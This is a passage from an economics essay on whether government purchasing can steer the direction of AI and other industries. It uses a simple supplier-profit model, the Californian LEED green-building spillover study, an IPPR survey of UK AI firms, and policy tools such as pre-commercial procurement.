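The safer cars are the clearest exception. Federal agencies were very small customers, yet most 1967 models had the steering column the government had asked for. Chinese facial recognition is also surprising, because a buyer might expect to have little influence over an industry with thousands of firms. Ten cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, and people tend to write about purchases that succeeded or failed strikingly.

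Some broader evidence suggests that what a buyer asks for matters. Naudé and Dimitri (2021), in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cite research by Czarnitzki and colleagues on 3,410 cases in Germany between 2010 and 2012. Public contracts that called for innovation raised German firms' sales of new products and services by an estimated €13 billion in 2012. Ordinary public contracts had no detectable relationship with such sales. Some of the €13 billion may have come from the government, so the figure does not measure spillover to private customers.

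### A model of one supplier

A simple model can explain much of the pattern. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government will keep buying a product only if the supplier makes a particular change. The following quantities affect the supplier's decision, all measured over the life of the contract:

- *R* is the supplier's total revenue, *m* is its profit margin, and *g* is the government's share of its sales. The profit it would lose by refusing is therefore *mgR*.
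- *F* is the cost of developing the change.
- *v* is the additional cost of keeping a separate version for the government.
- *L* is the profit the supplier would lose on its other customers if it gave everyone the change, for example because the product became more expensive or less useful to them.

The supplier complies if *mgR* is greater than *F* plus the smaller of *v* and *L*. It changes the whole product only if *L* is below *v*. Otherwise, making a separate version for the government is cheaper.

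The table works through three suppliers, each with a profit margin of 30 percent.

| | Small supplier | Large supplier, cheap separate version | Large supplier, expensive separate version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue (*R*) | $1 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Government share (*g*) | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Profit on government sales (*mgR*) | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |
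| Cost of the change (*F*) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of a separate version (*v*) | $15 million | $15 million | $100 million |
| Loss on other customers (*L*) | $5 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cheapest way to comply | $25 million | $35 million | $120 million |
| Result | Changes the whole product | Makes a government version | Refuses |

If they made the change for all customers, the small supplier and the large ones would both lose roughly 3 percent of their profits from private customers. That is only $5 million of the small supplier's $180 million, but $200 million of the large suppliers' almost $6 billion. The government's share of demand therefore matters partly because it determines how much other business the change puts at risk.

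When a separate version is cheap to make, as it often is for software, the government is more likely to get what it wants, but private customers are less likely to get it. When a separate version is expensive, as it probably was for a steering column, the supplier has to either change the product for every customer or refuse. If the large supplier in the last column would lose only $30 million on its other customers, the change would cost it a total of $50 million. That is less than the $60 million it earns from the government, so it would change the product for everyone.

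Private customers may also like the change, in which case *L* is negative. Suppose the change would bring the small supplier an additional $12 million from them. The supplier would not spend $20 million on development for that alone, but it would to keep the government's business as well. If private customers would bring in an additional $30 million, the supplier would make the change anyway, and the government's order would only appear to have caused it. A government purchase redirects a product for everyone only when the added revenue from private customers would fall somewhat short of the cost of the change.

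This helps to explain the 1967 cars. Carmakers expected a law would soon require similar equipment on every car, so they would have to pay to develop it anyway. Meeting the government's standards early cost them little more. The Chinese police contracts also fit this explanation, because they gave firms video that helped them develop commercial software as well, which could increase their private sales.

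The model can also show how reliably a buyer must detect false compliance. Suppose a supplier that pretends to comply loses only its government sales if officials find out. The small supplier would risk $120 million to save $25 million, so a 21 percent chance of detection is enough to make it comply. The large supplier with a cheap separate version would risk $60 million to save $35 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 58 percent. A minor customer therefore needs better tests than a major one, or a penalty larger than the loss of the contract.

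### When many firms share the orders

Suppose a government divides purchases worth *G* equally among *n* firms, each of which must spend *F* to meet the specification. At a profit margin of *m*, each firm earns *mG*/*n*, so it recovers *F* only if *n* is at most *mG*/*F*. If the government spends $1 billion, the margin is 30 percent and meeting the specification costs each firm $10 million, the limit is 30 firms. With 300 firms, each would sell about $3.3 million to the government and earn $1 million, a tenth of what it spent to meet the specification.

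The government could instead give the whole contract to the firm with the best product. But if every firm has to develop its product before the government chooses, and all have an equal chance of winning, each can expect the same *mG*/*n* on average. With more than 30 firms, not every firm would find it worthwhile to enter.

A government that just needs a good product may not mind if few firms respond, because one successful firm is enough. The number matters more if the government wants to redirect an industry. If 30 firms out of 300 build what it asks for, the other 270 keep developing what their private customers want, unless the new product is so successful that they copy it.

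Governments can make the problem worse by dividing their own demand. Suppose 50 local authorities spend the $1 billion in equal amounts, and each writes a different specification. Even a firm that won all of one authority's business would earn only $6 million on sales of $20 million, less than the $10 million cost of meeting that authority's specification, so no firm would make the change. If the authorities agreed on one specification, earnings from the same spending could cover that cost for 30 firms.

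The same reasoning explains why chip makers responded to government orders in the 1960s even though they had many rivals. Development was expensive, but they had few other customers and expected orders to grow rapidly. A firm that expects to share a growing market can afford to develop a product even if its current sales would not cover the cost.

### What the model leaves out

A government can be a more valuable customer than its spending alone suggests, because selling to it can improve a company's reputation. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1. Government work can also hurt a company's reputation if employees or private customers object to what the government wants.

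The model also assumes that a company cares only about profit and that both sides will keep to their terms. Anthropic, however, was willing to lose money over its policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened the company's sales to other customers, which put far more than *mgR* at stake. A supplier that expects a new administration to reverse the requirement will count only a year or two of government sales when it decides whether to spend *F*.

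Development can also fail, and Naudé and Dimitri's model includes this possibility. A company decides how much to spend on an AI system, and spending more makes success more likely. The government is more likely to fund the company if its system meets a high ethical standard. It pays a funded company one amount if development succeeds and a smaller amount if it fails. In the model, only the difference between the two payments affects how much the company spends.

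Suppose the first $1 million of spending raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, and success would earn the company $40 million from private customers. The expected gain is $0.8 million, so the company doesn't start. If the government promises another $20 million if the project succeeds, the expected gain rises to $1.2 million and the project becomes worth starting. If the government pays the $20 million whether or not the project succeeds, the company has no more reason to invest in making it work than before. A guaranteed payment can still help a company that lacks the cash to start.

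Naudé and Dimitri assume that the government can judge how ethical a system is, which may be the hardest part in practice. They recommend independent audits and "red teaming", in which outsiders look for faults. They also want checks to continue after the purchase, because a system that keeps learning may stop meeting the standard it met at first.

In both their model and the simple one above, a supplier's cost of making a change doesn't depend on what other firms do. But one firm's work can make the same change cheaper for others, especially when they follow a shared standard. A study of buildings in California provides evidence of this.

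### A test with green buildings

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a standard that awards buildings points for features such as efficient use of energy and water. The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, launched it in 1998. Some Californian cities later required new municipal buildings to meet the standard but did not require private developers to do so. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers in those cities adopted it too.

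The study used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. It compared 26 cities that had adopted such a policy with 180 that had not, matching them by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of residents' interest in the environment. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations. The comparison left out cities that imposed green building rules on private developers, since those rules could have produced the effect directly.

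For each year a policy had been in place, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than developers in the matched cities did, an increase of about 30 percent on the average of 7.4 private registrations over the whole period. The cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so the estimates imply nearly four additional private registrations for each additional public one.

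The effect also reached neighbouring cities. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that had no policy but bordered an adopting city with 291 similar cities elsewhere. Private registrations in the neighbouring cities rose by 0.15 a year, or 12 percent of their average. This is useful evidence because officials in an adopting city might have favoured green projects when issuing building permits, but could not do so next door.

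Architects, engineers and builders seem to have carried the practice from public to private buildings. They had little reason to take the LEED accreditation exam before developers wanted green buildings, and developers were reluctant to order such buildings until enough professionals knew how to design them. A city's policy guaranteed the professionals some customers. The number of accredited professionals rose by 9.2 a year more in the adopting cities than in the matched cities, or 22 percent of the average, although this estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

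To check this explanation, Simcoe and Toffel looked at policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. These policies should have had little direct effect on a local developer, but they increased the number of accredited professionals working in the region. Developers registered more private buildings where the policies had added more professionals. They also found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city, so supply and demand increased each other.

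Other explanations fit the evidence less well. There was no sign that the policies had more effect in cities whose residents already cared about the environment, as they should have if they worked mainly by making people aware of LEED. Nor was the effect greater in small markets with little competition, as it should have been if the policies worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. When Simcoe and Toffel followed each city over time, the increase in private registrations was no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it remained so in their neighbours. The number of accredited professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to grow faster before the policies took effect. Public discussion of a coming policy could explain this, but so could a regional trend towards green building that also led the adopting city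 to introduce its policy.

The conditions were also favourable. Government accounts for about 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and tenants pay 3 to 5 percent more for certified buildings. LEED was still new, so a city's choice could help it become the common standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government buys little, private customers gain little and the technology is mature. They did not measure whether the additional buildings reduced pollution.

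Government purchases can even reduce private use of the product they promote. Marron (1997) explains in *Buying Green* that if each additional unit of a green product costs more to make, government orders raise its price and private buyers turn to alternatives. If large-scale production is cheaper, private buyers may buy more too. A health service that places large orders for specialised AI software could drive private buyers away if only a few engineers can write it. Training more engineers would reduce that risk, much as accrediting architects did in California.

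### How dispersed AI applications are

Developers of AI applications have no common standard like LEED to follow, and they work on a wide range of products. The best picture of this range comes from Britain, where Jung and Desikan (2025), in *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, built a database of 3,256 AI firms for the think tank IPPR. They started with a list kept by the national research funding agency, searched online for information about each firm, and used a language model to classify the firms by what they do.

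Of the firms studied, 85 percent offered general improvements, such as better data analysis or customer service. The other 15 percent offered a specific solution in a specific sector, such as software that detects damp in homes. About 59 percent of the firms aimed their products at other businesses, about a quarter at government and 15 percent at consumers.

These figures are approximate. Jung and Desikan checked the information on only 50 firms by hand, and they call the findings "indicative and experimental". They also counted firms rather than sales or investment, so a company with three employees counts as much as Google's health business.

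Solving a specific problem also does not necessarily benefit society. The database's category covers any narrow problem in one sector, so software that helps private clinics send bills could qualify. IPPR's press release *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025) nevertheless describes the 15 percent as firms that solve "specific societal problems". A general product may be very useful to society, for example by helping social workers finish their paperwork and spend more time with families.

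The figures for individual sectors show the direction more clearly. Of 200 specialised uses of AI in health care, 48 were for diagnosis, 32 for drug development and 24 for prevention. None connected schools, employers and local services to improve the health of a whole community. Among 211 transport firms, 32 worked on autonomous vehicles and only two on journeys that combine several kinds of transport. None worked on on-demand public transport, which could help people in rural areas who don't have a car.

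The formula for many firms gives a rough estimate of how much a government would need to buy. About 800 of the firms in the database sell to government. If each had to spend $10 million on a change and earned a 30 percent margin, the government would need to buy about $27 billion worth of products for all of them to recover their costs. For the 24 prevention products, $800 million would be enough. A government therefore has a better chance of influencing AI if it concentrates its purchases on one purpose, although success would attract more firms and spread the orders more thinly.

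Many of these firms probably depend on the same few model developers. Fewer than half said they were developing their own models, and about as many gave no information. Jung and Desikan suspect most of the firms build on other companies' models, since a firm with its own technology would have reason to advertise it. They are inferring this from missing information, but the high cost of training a leading model makes it plausible.

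Government purchases are better suited to influencing which AI applications firms build than to changing the underlying models. Hospitals and schools may be essential customers for a small application firm, although each order reaches only a few of the many such firms. A change to a leading model could affect thousands of applications, but the model's developer depends little on government sales.

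### When a government needs several tools

Government purchases may be enough to steer an industry when the government is a major customer and can test the product, and when private customers would also benefit from the change. If one of these conditions is missing, the model helps identify what else would be useful.

If development is too expensive, a government can pay for part of it. Suppose it wants 50 firms to work on preventing illness, and each must spend $10 million on development. At a 30 percent margin, the firms would recover their costs only if the government bought nearly $1.7 billion worth of products. If it gave each firm a grant of $4 million, purchases of $1 billion would be enough. The grants would cost $200 million and reduce purchases by about $670 million. But the government would get useful products for the money it spent on purchases, while some of the grants would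 go to firms that failed.

European public bodies can reduce that waste through pre-commercial procurement, which Naudé and Dimitri describe. A buyer explains a need that no existing product meets and pays several companies for initial designs. It selects some of these companies to build prototypes, then at least two to produce a few working units. The companies normally keep the rights to what they invent. The buyer must hold a separate competition before it orders in quantity, so a company that developed a better product outside this process can still win.

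Five European hospitals used this method in 2015 and 2016 to develop a system for monitoring intensive care patients remotely. One of the companies, NewCompliance, later sold its product to hospitals in Europe and the United States. A group of Danish hospitals supported a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light, years before the COVID-19 pandemic created worldwide demand for it. These examples show that a small group of public buyers can help start products that later spread to other buyers, but Naudé and Dimitri do not say how many similar projects failed.

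If private buyers also need persuading, a subsidy can reach them directly. Jung and Desikan cite offshore wind, which was too expensive to compete in 2008. European governments guaranteed the price producers received, and costs fell by more than 60 percent between 2010 and 2021. Recent British projects have needed very little subsidy. A similar payment to employers or clinics that adopt a useful AI product would make sense if the product becomes cheaper or better as more people use it, but it would be wasteful if those employers or clinics were going to buy the product anyway.

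If a supplier would make the change only for the government, a rule is needed to reach everyone else. A rule that binds all competitors also reduces *L*, because customers cannot avoid the change by going to a rival. Powell and Jung propose requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to shift some of their electricity use away from peak hours. Public bodies could ask for this when they rent computing power, but most data centres serve private customers and would have little reason to follow. The rule would create demand for the AI software in all of them.

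Competition policy can help when only one or two companies can supply what the government needs and can therefore refuse its conditions. Powell and Jung report that Nvidia has about 80 percent of the market for AI chips and that three companies dominate cloud computing. A government could buy from smaller rivals to keep them in business, but this will achieve little if the leading companies can make it hard for customers to switch. *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, also calls for Britain to organise procurement, competition policy and international partnerships around a shared idea of what AI should do for the public.

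Some goals need public services as well as technology. For example, software that identifies patients at risk achieves little if no nurse is free to visit them. A health service that pays for the software but not for the visits may conclude that the software doesn't work, and firms may then stop developing it.

Using several tools together can waste public money, because a company may receive a grant, a tax credit and a guaranteed order for work it would have done for the order alone. Departments may also work against each other, as they did when American purchasing rules favoured OSI while research money strengthened the internet. About 22 percent of the firms in IPPR's database had received public funds, yet Jung and Desikan found that Innovate UK, the agency that awards many British innovation grants, had no full account of how its funding related to the government's wider goals. They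 recommend starting with a few areas where departments already agree on the problem, and reviewing the results before expanding.
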